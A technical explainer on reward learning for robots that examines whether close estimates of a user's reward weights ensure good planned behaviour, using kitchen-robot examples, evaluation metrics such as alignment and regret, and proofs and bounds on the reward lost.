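# Do accurate estimates of a user's reward weights guarantee good task performance?

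## How a robot learns reward weights and how the result is scored

Reward learning methods in robotics and machine learning infer what a person wants from a machine when the person cannot easily write it down. The robot usually estimates how much the person cares about each of a few measurable properties of its behaviour, then plans the behaviour that scores best under that estimate. Researchers often evaluate the first step separately by measuring how close the estimated values are to the true ones. This measure is useful to the extent that accurate estimates lead to behaviour the person would rate highly.

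Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, offer an everyday case, a robot that carries dishes around a kitchen. A short path saves time, but it may pass close to things the dishes can hit. One user minds the delay more, another minds the crockery. Path length and risk of collision are the features here, the measured properties of a trajectory, where a trajectory is the whole course of the robot's motion from start to finish. Most work in this field assumes that the user's liking for a trajectory T is a weighted sum of its features:

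R(T, w) = w · φ(T) = w₁φ₁(T) + … + wₙφₙ(T)

Here φ(T) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. The robot cannot see the user's true weights, w_user, and its estimate of them is w'.

Suppose the kitchen offers two routes. The direct route is 4 metres long and has a risk score of 6, while the route around the table is 7 metres long and has a risk score of 2. Length and risk both lower the reward, so each is multiplied by its weight and subtracted. For a user who puts a weight of .5 on each, the direct route has a reward of −5.0 and the route around the table −4.5, so this user prefers to go around. A user in more of a hurry, with weights of .7 on length and .3 on risk, prefers the direct route because the rewards are then −4.6 and −5.5.

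Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, argue that a weighted sum can model what people want because its features can be as complex as one likes, even though the sum looks crude. That is fair, but whoever picks the features, usually an expert in the task, then has to capture that complexity.

A planner turns the weights into behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a function ρ, with ρ(w) = arg max R(T, w), which takes a weight vector w and returns the best available trajectory T. The available trajectories depend on the instance, meaning one particular planning problem with its robot, starting point, goals and constraints, so the same weights can produce a different path in a different kitchen. Many different weights can also produce the same path. In the two-route kitchen, any user who puts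 less than four sevenths of the total weight on length gets the way round, whether the share is .1 or .55. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) reports more generally that whole families of reward parameters often induce indistinguishable behaviour.

### From answers to weights

A robot can estimate w_user through inverse reinforcement learning, in which an expert demonstrates the task and the robot looks for weights that would make the demonstrated trajectory a good one. But steering a robot arm with many joints is hard even for experts, and Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, add that what people demonstrate tends to differ from what they prefer.

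The other common method is to show the user two trajectories and ask which one they prefer. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that these comparisons are easy to give but inefficient, because each answer is binary while the reward weights are continuous and may have many dimensions. The two methods also combine well, since demonstrations can supply a rough starting belief about the weights and comparisons can then refine it.

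The difference in features between options A and B is ψ = φ(A) − φ(B). Ignoring ties, a user who never errs picks A exactly when w_user · ψ is positive, so each answer rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary. In the kitchen, a user who picks the way round reveals only that length carries less than four sevenths of the weight. After k answers, the robot keeps the region of weights consistent with all k.

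Real users err, mostly when the options are close. The standard repair is the Boltzmann model, also called the noisily rational or Luce–Shepard model, in which the chance of choosing a trajectory grows with the exponential of its reward. For two options it reduces to

P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_user · ψ))

For the user with weights (.5, .5), the rewards of the two kitchen routes differ by .5, so the user picks the way round about 62% of the time. If the gap were zero, the model would give each route a probability of 50%, and as the gap widens, the probability of picking the higher-reward route approaches 100%. With more than two options, the probability of each is its exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all the options. Dennler and colleagues extend this to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of such choices, each made from the options not yet ranked.

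With this model, the robot keeps a probability distribution over w instead of discarding weights outright. After each answer, it multiplies the distribution by the probability that a user with weights w would have answered that way. The robot needs a single vector to plan with, so Wilde and colleagues use the mean of the final distribution as w'.

The noise model also affects which questions are worth asking. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates and must learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. A method that tries to halve the possibilities would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can answer. The paper also proves that the popular objective of removing as much probability volume as possible reaches its maximum on a question with identical options. It proposes using information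 gain instead, which favours questions whose answer is clear to the user but uncertain to the robot.

For learning, *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) replaces the Boltzmann form with the assumption that the user picks the better path with one fixed probability, however similar the two paths are. The simulated users in the experiments made more errors when the paths were similar, but the learner worked despite this mismatch.

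### Scores for an estimate

Wilde and Alonso-Mora group the scores in use by what they measure. Parameter-based measures compare w' with w_user and don't take the robot's behaviour into account. Reward-based measures run the planner on w' and calculate the reward of the resulting trajectory T' under w_user. Predictive measures test how well w' predicts the user's answers to new comparisons.

In their worked example, a robot moves across a plane at constant speed along Dubins paths, which are curves that a vehicle with a limited turning circle can follow. The features are path length and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes, squared and summed along the path), both negated. The user's weights are (.5, .5) and the estimate is (.4, .6). In the table, T_user is the user's best trajectory.

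| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, α | w' · w_user / (‖w'‖ ‖w_user‖) | .98 | 1 |
| Mean squared weight error | average of (w'ᵢ − w_user,ᵢ)² over the n features | .01 | 0 |
| Rescaled weight error | (1 − α) / 2 | .0097 | 0 |
| Returned reward | R(T', w_user) | −5.92 | −5.84 |
| Regret | R(T_user, w_user) − R(T', w_user) | .08 | 0 |
| Relative reward | R(T', w_user) / R(T_user, w_user) | about .98 | 1 |
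| Log-likelihood | average of log P(answer given w') over held-out comparisons | depends on the answers | 0 |

The dot product w' · w_user is .4 × .5 + .6 × .5 = .5, and the vectors have lengths .721 and .707. Alignment is therefore .5 / (.721 × .707) = .98, the cosine of an angle of about 11 degrees. For relative reward, when rewards are negative, as here, one inverts the fraction so that worse behaviour still scores below 1. When rewards can take either sign, one has to normalise them first.

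An alignment of .98 is less impressive than it sounds, because even an uninformed guess can score high. If both weights are known to be positive, a robot that asked no questions and guessed (.5, .5) would score at least .71 for any user.

The reward figures apply only to this instance. In the two-route kitchen, the same two vectors give zero regret, because (.4, .6) sends the robot round the table just as (.5, .5) does. Their alignment is .98 in every instance. Parameter-based measures are attractive because they generalize in this way, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that a robot with exactly the right weights could plan the user's best trajectory in any instance with the same features. But when the weights are not exactly right, alignment contains no information about the planner.

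The metric uses an angle rather than a plain distance because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the distance but not the robot's behavior. If the estimate (.4, .6) is multiplied by ten, every trajectory's reward is also multiplied by ten, so the order of the trajectories stays the same and the planner returns the same path. The mean squared error against (.5, .5) jumps from .01 to 21.25, while the cosine of the angle does not change. Bıyık and Sadigh deal with the same redundancy during learning. Since w and cw express the same preferences for any positive c, they restrict the search to vectors of length at most 1.

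The length of w does matter in the Boltzmann model, though, because a longer w means the user chooses more consistently. A user with weights (5, 5) prefers the same route as one with (.5, .5), but picks it over the other route about 99% of the time instead of 62%. Changing the length of w therefore affects log-likelihood but not alignment.

The cosine does change, however, when a single feature is rescaled. If the kitchen path is measured in centimetres instead of metres, each user's weight on length must shrink a hundredfold to keep the preferences the same. The true vector becomes (.005, .5) and the estimate (.004, .6). Their cosine rises from .98 to above .9999, although the routes, the user and the robot's plan are unchanged. A reported cosine therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers scaled the features. *CRED* (2026), a paper on choosing environments and questions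 for preference learning, accounts for this by computing rewards under the true and the learned weights over a grid of feature vectors and reporting the correlation between the two sets of rewards. The grid's ranges come from trajectories sampled in each environment.

Unlike the other measures, log-likelihood needs only the user's answers. Suppose a held-out question offers the two kitchen routes and the user picks the way round. The estimate (.4, .6) gave that answer a probability of .77, for a log-likelihood of −.26, while the true weights gave it only .62, for −.47. A single answer can therefore favour the wrong vector. Over many repetitions of the question, the true weights score higher, with an average of −.66 against −.72. Prediction accuracy is a coarser measure, the share of held-out comparisons in which w' correctly predicts the user's choice. *ABC-Align* (2026) computes both on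 10,000 held-out pairs, along with a weight error, and treats accuracy as the main result. Both measures depend on which comparisons the researchers hold out, and a test set full of easy questions will make a mediocre estimate look good.

### The alignment measure since 2017

Later papers trace alignment to Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, taught a simulated car from comparisons, choosing each question to remove as much as possible of the remaining volume of weight vectors. Alignment suits this method because the questions are meant to narrow the set of candidate weights, and alignment measures whether the set has narrowed toward the right direction. Bıyık and colleagues used the same measure two years later in their work on information gain.

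Wilde and colleagues used α in 2020 mainly to argue against it. They rescaled it to the weight error (1 − α)/2, which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for the opposite one. They argued that an error in the weights may leave the best path unchanged, while a small error may still produce a path the user finds poor. They added that the weight error is identical for every task instance, so it cannot show how well the robot will do on a new one. They reasoned that users do not care what weights a motion planner uses, so they preferred to score the path itself. Their score is the cost the user assigns to the path divided by the lowest achievable cost, minus one.

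The next year Wilde and colleagues, working with two of the researchers who had originally used alignment, defined alignment and relative reward side by side. Wilde and Alonso-Mora then reviewed the literature and found that both kinds of measure were widely used but their defects were rarely discussed. They proved that the loss in reward has no upper limit whenever alignment is below 1, and in simulation they found only weak correlations between alignment and relative reward.

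Dennler and colleagues cite the review but still report alignment alongside regret, calling the two kinds of score complementary. In their most abstract test, 100 simulated users each ranked sets of four trajectories thirty times. With four features, the information-gain method averaged an alignment of .93 and a regret of .12 over the thirty rounds; with thirty-two features, the figures were .37 and 2.12. The three methods they compared ranked in the same order on both scores at every number of features tested. However, the test covered only parameter estimation, with features confined to a ball and no route to plan around an obstacle.

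In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (circulated in 2026 for a May 2027 conference), Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) report alignment as a main result, again alongside regret. They use a stricter definition, computing the alignment of each candidate vector in the robot's belief with w_user and averaging the results, rather than taking the angle between w_user and the average of the belief. They do this because the average of a very vague belief can still point in exactly the right direction. For example, with two features, suppose a robot knows only that the true direction lies somewhere in a half-circle, and the half-circle happens to be centred on that direction. The robot would score 1 if alignment were computed from the average of its belief, but about .64 if it were computed for each candidate and then averaged.

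### Why the users are simulated

Every formula in the table except the last contains w_user, which nobody can look up for a real person. The robot has to learn the weights because people can't state them. People may not even have such a vector. Wilde and colleagues note that users may consider features the robot lacks, or may not follow a linear reward at all.

Researchers therefore simulate the user. They draw a weight vector at random, treat it as the true one, and have a program answer the robot's questions according to the Boltzmann model or a similar one. The robot learns from the answers, and the researchers then compare w' with the vector they drew. This gives exact scores and is easy to repeat thousands of times. However, the simulated user judges by exactly the features the robot uses, combines them linearly and errs in the way the model assumes. Real people may not, so a method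 that scores well in simulation can still work poorly with them.

Researchers have fewer ways to score the result with human participants. They can ask participants to rate the final behaviour, or hold back some of their answers and compute log-likelihood or accuracy on those. Mirenzi and Admoni took another approach in their study of 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each task came with a picture of the correct arrangement, which gave the experimenters a true weight vector and let them report alignment and regret for human teachers. However, that vector represented the preferences shown in the picture, not the participants' own.

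## Proofs that a close estimate can lose any amount of reward

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that a robot can lose any amount of reward when the alignment between its estimate and the user's weights is below 1. In their Theorem 1, the regret is unbounded for user weights w_user and an estimate w' whose alignment is at least δ but less than 1, where δ can be any number below 1, such as .999999. They add that the same proof covers the mean squared error of the weights.

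The paper leaves its proofs to supplementary material. What follows is a reconstruction, and their own argument may run differently.

Unless w' and w_user point in exactly the same direction, some change in the features raises the reward computed with w' and lowers the reward computed with w_user. One such change is d, the difference w' − w_user after both vectors are scaled to length 1. The dot product of the two scaled vectors is α, so the dot product of d with the scaled w' is 1 − α, which is positive, and with the scaled w_user it is α − 1, which is negative.

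Suppose an instance has only two trajectories, one with features f and the other with features f + Md, where M > 0. The planner, using w', picks the second. The user would have picked the first and loses M(1 − α)‖w_user‖. The definition of an instance doesn't limit M, so the loss can be arbitrarily large even though the weights stay fixed.

### Two routes and an exchange rate

The same argument applies to a robot that trades path length against risk. A user with weights (.5, .5) on length and risk will accept up to one extra metre of path to remove one point of risk. A robot with the estimate (.4, .6) will accept up to 1.5 metres, because .6/.4 = 1.5. Both accept a detour that adds less than 1 metre per point of risk removed, and both reject one that adds more than 1.5, so the wrong weights can do harm only between those rates. The two kitchen routes described earlier differ by 3 metres and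 4 points of risk, or .75 metres per point, which is why the wrong weights did no harm there.

The short route has features (−1, −(M+1)), so it is 1 metre long with a risk of M + 1. At a rate of 1.2 extra metres per unit of risk avoided, the detour has features (−(1+1.2M), −1). Under w', the short route has a reward of −1 − .6M and the detour −1 − .48M, so the planner picks the detour. Under the user's weights, the short route has a reward of −1 − .5M and the detour −1 − .6M, so the user prefers the short route and loses .1M of reward when the planner picks the detour.

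| M | Short route (length, risk) | Detour (length, risk) | User's cost, short route | User's cost, detour | Loss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m, 2 | 2.2 m, 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | .1 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1 m, 11 | 13 m, 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 1000 | 1 m, 1001 | 1201 m, 1 | 501 | 601 | 100 | just under 20% |

Alignment is .98 and the mean squared error .01 in every row.

A better estimate narrows the gap between the two exchange rates but doesn't close it. With w' = (.499, .501), alignment is about .999998 and the robot will accept up to 1.004 metres per point, so it still takes a detour at 1.002 metres per point, which falls in the gap. The user now loses only .001M, so losing 100 requires M = 100,000 instead of 1000.

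The construction extends to squared error because, for any squared error above zero, some estimates with exactly that error point in a different direction from w_user. It doesn't work on estimates that differ from w_user only in length, since those lose no reward. If researchers first scale positive weights to sum to 1, every estimate with a nonzero error differs from w_user in direction.

### Loss as a share of what the user has to pay

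The last column of the table is less alarming than the one before it. The user's cost for the detour is (1 + .6M)/(1 + .5M) times the cost of the short route. This ratio stays below 1.2, so the relative reward stays above .83 however large M gets. A user whose cost is at least 501 on either route may not care much about another 100.

No other instance can do much worse for this pair of vectors, as long as every feature is a cost. The user's true cost for any trajectory is between .5/.6 = 5/6 and .5/.4 = 5/4 of the cost the robot computes. The robot picks the trajectory with the lowest computed cost, so that trajectory's true cost is at most 5/4 ÷ 5/6 = 1.5 times the lowest possible true cost, and the relative reward can't fall below two thirds.

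However, this floor depends on the two weight vectors, and their alignment alone doesn't determine it. Suppose a user minds one broken cup as much as 100 seconds of delay, so the penalties are 1 per cup and .01 per second. The robot estimates 1 per cup and .0001 per second, so it treats a cup as worth 10,000 seconds. The alignment of (1, .01) and (1, .0001) is still about .99995, because the weight on seconds is so small relative to the weight on cups that a hundredfold error barely changes the vector's direction.

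Suppose the robot now chooses between breaking one cup without delay, with costs (1, 0), and taking a 9,999-second detour that spares the cup, with costs (0, 9999). Under the robot's weights, the detour costs .9999, slightly less than the cup, so the robot takes the detour, which lasts more than two and three-quarter hours. Under the user's weights, the detour costs 99.99 and the cup costs 1, so the robot's choice has about 100 times the optimal cost.

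If the estimated weight on delay had been .000001 per second, alignment would still be about .99995, and a long enough detour could give the user a penalty nearly 10,000 times the smallest possible. So alignment alone limits neither the difference in reward nor the ratio. Alignment also depends on the units. If delay is counted in units of 100 seconds, the original pair of vectors has an alignment of only .71, although the robot makes the same choice.

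Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, argue for a third way to count the loss. They divide it by the difference in reward between the best and worst behaviour available in the environment, because a loss of ε is large if only slightly more than ε could have been lost. By this count, the robot in the table loses everything in every row, even the first, where the loss is only .1, because it takes the worse of its two routes. The 20% ceiling looks reassuring only because it includes penalties that the user would have incurred on either route.

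### Squared error can miss a complete reversal

Mean squared error can be very small even when two weight vectors represent opposite preferences. The vectors (.001, .001) and (−.001, −.001) have a mean squared error of .000004, which is 2,500 times smaller than the .01 between (.4, .6) and (.5, .5). Yet the first two vectors rank every two trajectories in opposite order, except for ties, so a planner that uses one vector returns the trajectory that a user with the other likes least. Alignment does not share this defect, since the alignment of these two vectors is −1, the lowest possible value.

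Skalse and colleagues make the point for reward functions in general. Multiplying any reward function by a small enough positive number brings it arbitrarily close to its own negative, but the two rank behaviours in opposite orders unless the reward is constant. This failure occurs even in the ordinary two-route kitchen, where a user with weights (.001, .001) prefers the route round the table, but the negated weights send the robot along the direct route.

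Wilde and Alonso-Mora assume positive weights, which rules out an exact reversal, but users with very different preferences can still have weights that are close together. The vectors (.001, .000001) and (.000001, .001) are both positive and have a mean squared error of about .000001, but one user cares almost only about length and the other almost only about risk, so their alignment is .002. Scaling all vectors to the same norm before comparing them fixes this problem but not the one in Theorem 1, which applies to vectors of any norm.

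### A perfect score in training and a poor one in a test

If close weights don't guarantee good performance, the natural remedy is to run the planner and score what it produces. But Wilde and colleagues warned in 2021 that relative reward depends on the scenarios used to compute it.

The Dubins-path example of Wilde and Alonso-Mora shows the problem on a small scale. The estimates (.4, .6) and (.6, .4) are equally close to the user's weights of (.5, .5). In one instance, (.4, .6) loses .08 and (.6, .4) loses .52. With the goal in a different place, (.4, .6) loses .17 and (.6, .4) loses nothing. Choosing the better estimate in the first instance would therefore mean using the worse one in the second.

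Suppose that an estimate w' earns a relative reward of at least δ in a training instance, for some δ below 1. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove in Theorem 2 that there are test instances in which its relative reward has no lower bound above 0.

In a small example with the user who has the cups, the robot chooses in training between breaking a cup and taking a 50-second detour. The detour lowers the user's reward by .5 and a broken cup lowers it by 1, so the robot should take the detour. It does so under any estimate that values a cup at more than 50 seconds, and earns a perfect relative reward of 1. Training therefore cannot distinguish the true value of 100 seconds from 10,000 or a million. In the test, the detour takes 9,999 seconds. A robot that values a cup at 10,000 seconds still takes it, and its relative reward is about .01. A robot that values a cup at a million seconds would also take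 a detour of 999,999 seconds and earn about .0001. The robot's training score stays perfect however many times it repeats the training task, but that score doesn't determine how well it does in the test.

This construction changes the estimate along with the test, and each estimate taken alone has a floor above 0. This affects how to read the theorem, which introduces w' before the test instance. The theorem cannot hold when the features are all costs and the weights are all positive and fixed, as in the Dubins example. With weights of (.5, .5) and (.4, .6), for instance, the floor is two thirds in every test instance.

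If features can subtract reward as well as add it, the lower bound on relative reward disappears. Suppose the two weight vectors are the same as before, and the robot can choose between an option with features (1, 1) and another with features (−5, 5.02). The user's rewards for these options are 1 and .01, but the robot computes 1 and 1.012, so it takes the second option and earns a relative reward of .01. If 5.02 is replaced with 5.0002, the robot still takes the second option, and the relative reward falls to .0001. The same estimate would earn a perfect score in a training instance that offered (1, 1) and (.5, .5).

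In this example the relative reward falls to .01 while the absolute loss stays below 1, the opposite of the table of routes, where the loss grew without limit and the relative reward held steady. The example also shows a weakness of relative reward as a measure, since adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory would raise it from .01 to .91 without changing any choice or loss.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest, but do not test, two ways to soften Theorem 2. Researchers could search for the test instances in which the estimate does worst, instead of picking them at random. This might yield a bound on the error in any test instance. They could also adjust the estimate after learning. Of all the weight vectors that earn as much in training as the learned one, they would choose the one with the best worst-case result in the test instance. In the cup example, they would choose among all values above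 50 seconds per cup with the long detours in mind, instead of keeping the value the learner returned.

### The weights come first and the instance afterwards

Theorem 1 depends on choosing the instance after w_user and w' are known. For every w_user, every w' that points in a different direction and every number L, there is an instance in which the regret exceeds L. For example, the detour in the table adds 1.2 metres per point of risk avoided, a number that was chosen because it lies between the user's rate and the robot's.

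The claim is false in the opposite order, where the task is chosen first. A single task with a limited range of rewards limits how much any estimate can lose. The task in the row with M = 1000 has only two routes, so the loss is either 0 or 100. The planner picks the short route whenever length carries more than five elevenths of the total weight, which is true of every vector with an alignment above .996. For this task, an alignment that high guarantees the best possible behaviour.

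The loss jumps near the threshold. With a weight of .455 on length and .545 on risk, the robot takes the short route, but with .454 and .546 it takes the detour and the user loses 100. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the general pattern. The reward collected is a linear function of the user's weights when the estimate is fixed, but usually a non-linear function of the estimate when the user's weights are fixed. If the planner chooses from a discrete set of trajectories, the reward stays constant over a range of estimates and then jumps. Obstacles have a similar effect in continuous space, where a range of weights produces the same tightest path around one side of an obstacle until the weight on length is high enough for the planner to switch sides.

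The loss is therefore unbounded across the whole set of possible instances. A robot confined to a kitchen will not meet a detour of 1,201 metres, and if there is a fixed limit on how far apart the features of two trajectories can be, the loss has an upper bound that falls as the angle between the weight vectors shrinks. The theorem also does not establish how often harmful instances occur, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora study in simulations. They list as a limitation that they do not determine which kinds of features make the problem worse or allow a tighter bound.

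Even if the features are bounded, a small angle can be unsafe when the bound is high compared with what is at stake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent earns 0 per step in a common state, −1 in an intermediate state and a large reward M in a goal state. From the common state, each attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, the agent can go on to the goal or stay where it is, and the goal leads back to the common state. The features are the shares of time the agent spends in each state, so none can exceed 1, and the three rewards are the weights.

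Let M be 20 and ε be .01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state for every step in each of the other two. It earns 19 per 102 steps, or about .19 per step, which is the highest possible average. An agent that reaches the intermediate state and stays there earns −1 per step, which is the lowest possible.

Suppose the estimate puts the reward of the intermediate state at 1 instead of −1. The true weights (0, −1, 20) and the estimate (0, 1, 20) have an alignment of .995. Under the estimate, staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, while moving on earns 21/102, or about .21. The agent therefore stays and earns the lowest possible true reward. With these weights, this happens for any ε below 1/19. The alignment is high because both vectors give the goal the same large weight, but the agent can reach the goal so rarely that this weight has little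 effect on its choice.

Marklund and colleagues also give a reason to expect errors in this direction. People often choose something because of what it leads to. For example, a person who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike the taste of vegetables but want to stay healthy. A learning method that treats such choices as evidence of immediate reward will credit the intermediate state with some of the value of the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with a standard method if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, the data are unlimited, and people judge each step by its reward plus the best future reward it makes possible. The method then recovers the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. In the three-state task, optimizing this value produces the worst behaviour whenever M is more than slightly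 above 1 and ε is small. So the learning method itself can produce error in the harmful direction, without an adversary who picks the instance to suit the estimate. The proof of the damage covers only this task. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some low-reward states that lead to them are easy to stay in, but they leave a general theorem to future work.

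## Conditions under which a small weight error limits the loss

Let the feature diameter D be the largest distance between the feature vectors of any two trajectories available in the instance. Fixing D limits the losses in Theorem 1, and the proof takes a few lines.

Let Δ = φ(T_user) − φ(T') be the difference in features between the user's best trajectory and the one planned with w'. The regret is then w_user · Δ. The planner picked T' because no other trajectory, including T_user, scores higher under w', so w' · Δ is zero or negative. Subtracting it can't make the total smaller, and therefore

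regret = w_user · Δ ≤ (w_user − w') · Δ ≤ ‖w_user − w'‖ · ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖w_user − w'‖ · D

The second inequality holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the third follows from the definition of D.

The two kitchen routes differ by 3 metres and 4 points of risk, so D is 5. For the user with weights (.5, .5) and the estimate (.4, .6), the weight vectors are .141 apart and the bound on the loss is .71, but the actual loss is zero. The estimate (.6, .4) is equally far from the true weights, but it makes the robot take the direct route, and the loss is .5. A bound that depends only on distance must therefore be at least .5 for both estimates.

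The same formula works with mean squared error (MSE), since ‖w_user − w'‖ = √(n · MSE), where n is the number of features. An MSE of .01 gives a bound of .141 · D with two features and .57 · D with 32, so the same MSE does not give the same guarantee for feature sets of different sizes.

In the expression (w_user − w') · Δ, only the part of the weight error that lies along Δ affects the loss, so many errors do no harm. If every route through a building passes equally close to people, the robot can be very wrong about the weight on closeness and still plan the best route. Statistical theory often measures the error along the directions seen in the data, which may not be the directions in which the robot's options differ.

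### From the angle to the loss

Since the length of w' doesn't affect the plan, the bound also holds for cw' with any positive c, and one may use whichever c makes it smallest. The shortest distance from w_user to the line of vectors cw' is ‖w_user‖ times the sine of the angle between the two vectors. Since α is the cosine of that angle, the sine is √(1 − α²), and for any α above 0

regret ≤ ‖w_user‖ · √(1 − α²) · D

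If α is 0 or negative, the best choice is a c close to 0, which leaves a bound of ‖w_user‖ · D. No plan can lose more than that anyway, so an estimate that is off by 90 degrees or more gives no guarantee.

The bound is tight. Two trajectories can have features that differ by a vector of length D, perpendicular to w' and in the plane of the two weight vectors. They then score equally under w', but the user prefers one by exactly ‖w_user‖ · √(1 − α²) · D. Tilting the difference vector very slightly can make the worse trajectory score higher under w', and the user then loses almost the full amount. For the robot that accepts 1.5 extra metres per point of risk, this worst case is a detour at just under 1.5 metres per point. With the detours tabulated earlier, at 1.2 metres per point, the user loses a little under half of what the bound allows (100 against 217 when M is 1000).

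| Alignment | Angle | √(1 − α²) | Loss the bound allows in the two-route kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 25.8° | .436 | 1.54 |
| .98 | 11.5° | .199 | .70 |
| .99 | 8.1° | .141 | .499 |
| .999 | 2.6° | .045 | .16 |
| .9999 | .8° | .014 | .05 |

The bound on the loss shrinks slowly as the alignment α approaches 1. Near 1, √(1 − α²) is about √(2(1 − α)), so halving the bound requires cutting 1 − α to a quarter of its value. Raising α from .98 to .99 halves 1 − α but lowers the bound by only 29%. Guaranteeing a loss below 1% of ‖w_user‖ · D requires an alignment of .99995.

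In the two-route kitchen, the user with equal weights loses either zero or .5. At an alignment of .98, the bound on the loss is above .5, so it rules out neither outcome. At .99, the bound is just below .5, so the loss must be zero. More generally, once the bound falls below the gap between the user's best and second-best trajectories, the planner must pick the best one.

The angular bound also explains the case of the robot that took a 9,999-second detour to save one cup. Its alignment was .99995 with delay in seconds and .71 with delay in units of 100 seconds. The feature diameter also changes with the units, from 9,999 to 100, and the bound is 99 in both cases. The user's actual loss was also 99. An alignment figure therefore becomes informative once it is reported with the diameter and the length of w_user in the same units.

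Even then, the bound can be too loose to rule out any policy. In the three-state task of Marklund and colleagues, where an alignment of .995 led to the worst possible behaviour, w_user has a length of about 20 because the weight on the goal is large. The bound therefore allows a loss of 2.8 per step, but the best and worst policies differ by only 1.19.

### Long tasks have large diameters

Many learning problems have no fixed end. In these problems, the robot follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes each step count less than the one before. The policy's feature expectations μ, the expected sum of γᵗφ(sₜ) over all steps t, replace φ(T), and the policy's value is w · μ.

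If no state has a feature vector longer than φmax, the discounted sum of feature vectors has length at most φmax · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = φmax / (1 − γ). Two such sums can therefore be at most 2φmax / (1 − γ) apart. They can be this far apart if an agent can stay forever either in a state with features f or in one with features −f, where f has length φmax. At γ = .99, the maximum distance is 200φmax. If the user's weight vector has length 1 and no feature vector is longer than 1, a single step can earn at most 1, but an alignment of .999 between the estimated and true weights still allows a loss of 8.9.

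A diameter of this size mostly reflects how many steps count toward the total. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step and lowers the permitted loss to .089. This per-step figure is less reassuring when the user mainly cares about a single event, such as one broken plate, because the bound grows with the length of the task but the benefit at stake doesn't.

Knowing more about the task can tighten the bound on D. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that each of k features lies between 0 and 1, which gives a diameter of at most √k / (1 − γ). One of its test problems is a grid divided into 64 regions, with γ = .99 and one feature per region indicating whether the agent is there. The general formula gives a bound of 800, but because the agent can be in only one region at a time, the diameter is at most √2 / (1 − γ),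 or about 141.

### Proportional errors when every feature is a cost

The argument behind the floor of two thirds on relative reward in the previous section works for any positive weights when every feature is a cost, and it needs no diameter. Let M be the largest of the ratios w_user,i / w'ᵢ over the features i, and m the smallest. The user's true cost for any trajectory then lies between m and M times the computed cost, so

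true cost of T' ≤ M · computed cost of T' ≤ M · computed cost of T_user ≤ (M / m) · true cost of T_user

Since 1/m is the largest ratio the other way up, the factor is

M / m = max(w_user,i / w'ᵢ) · max(w'ᵢ / w_user,i)

For (.5, .5) and (.4, .6) this is 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5, as before. The bound is also tight, since it can be reached when one option incurs only the cost the robot underrates most, another incurs only the cost it overrates most, and the two options tie under w'.

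The factor M / m depends on the proportional error in each weight, however small the weight is. If every estimated weight is within 5% of the true one, the user's cost is at most 10.5% above the lowest possible. If every weight is within 10%, the cost is at most 22% above the lowest, and if every weight is within 50%, it is at most three times the lowest. In the example of the cup and the delay, where one weight was wrong by a factor of 100, M / m is 100. Changing a feature's units scales its true and estimated weights equally, so M / m stays the same. The length of the task and the length of the longest detour don't affect it either.

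The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. Estimating a weight as exactly zero for something the user minds makes the factor infinite, so the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that drops features it estimates to be irrelevant. A feature that can both add and subtract reward breaks the first step of the proof, because terms of opposite sign can cancel in one total and not in the other. For a robot whose features can only subtract reward, the largest proportional error is more useful to report than alignment, and computing it in a simulation takes no extra data.

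### Flat stretches, jumps and curves

The bounds so far are ceilings. The loss below them follows a pattern that depends on the highest reward available at each weight vector,

V(w) = max over T of w · φ(T)

Each trajectory's return, plotted against the weights, is a straight line, or a plane when there are more features, and V is the highest of these at each point. In the two-route kitchen, let p be the share of the weight on length. The direct route has a return of −6 + 2p and the way round has a return of −2 − 5p, so V equals −2 − 5p up to p = 4/7 and −6 + 2p after that.

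The regret of an estimate w' is the gap, measured at w_user, between V and the line that touches V at w'. That line gives the reward of T' at each weight, so its height at w_user is the reward the user gets, while V(w_user) is the highest reward the user could have got. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) proves this identity for costs, where the curve is the lowest achievable cost and is concave rather than convex.

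When the robot has finitely many trajectories, V consists of flat pieces. Each piece sits above one equivalence region, a set of weight vectors that share a best trajectory. If w' and w_user lie in the same region, the touching plane coincides with V over that region, so the loss is zero however far apart the two vectors are.

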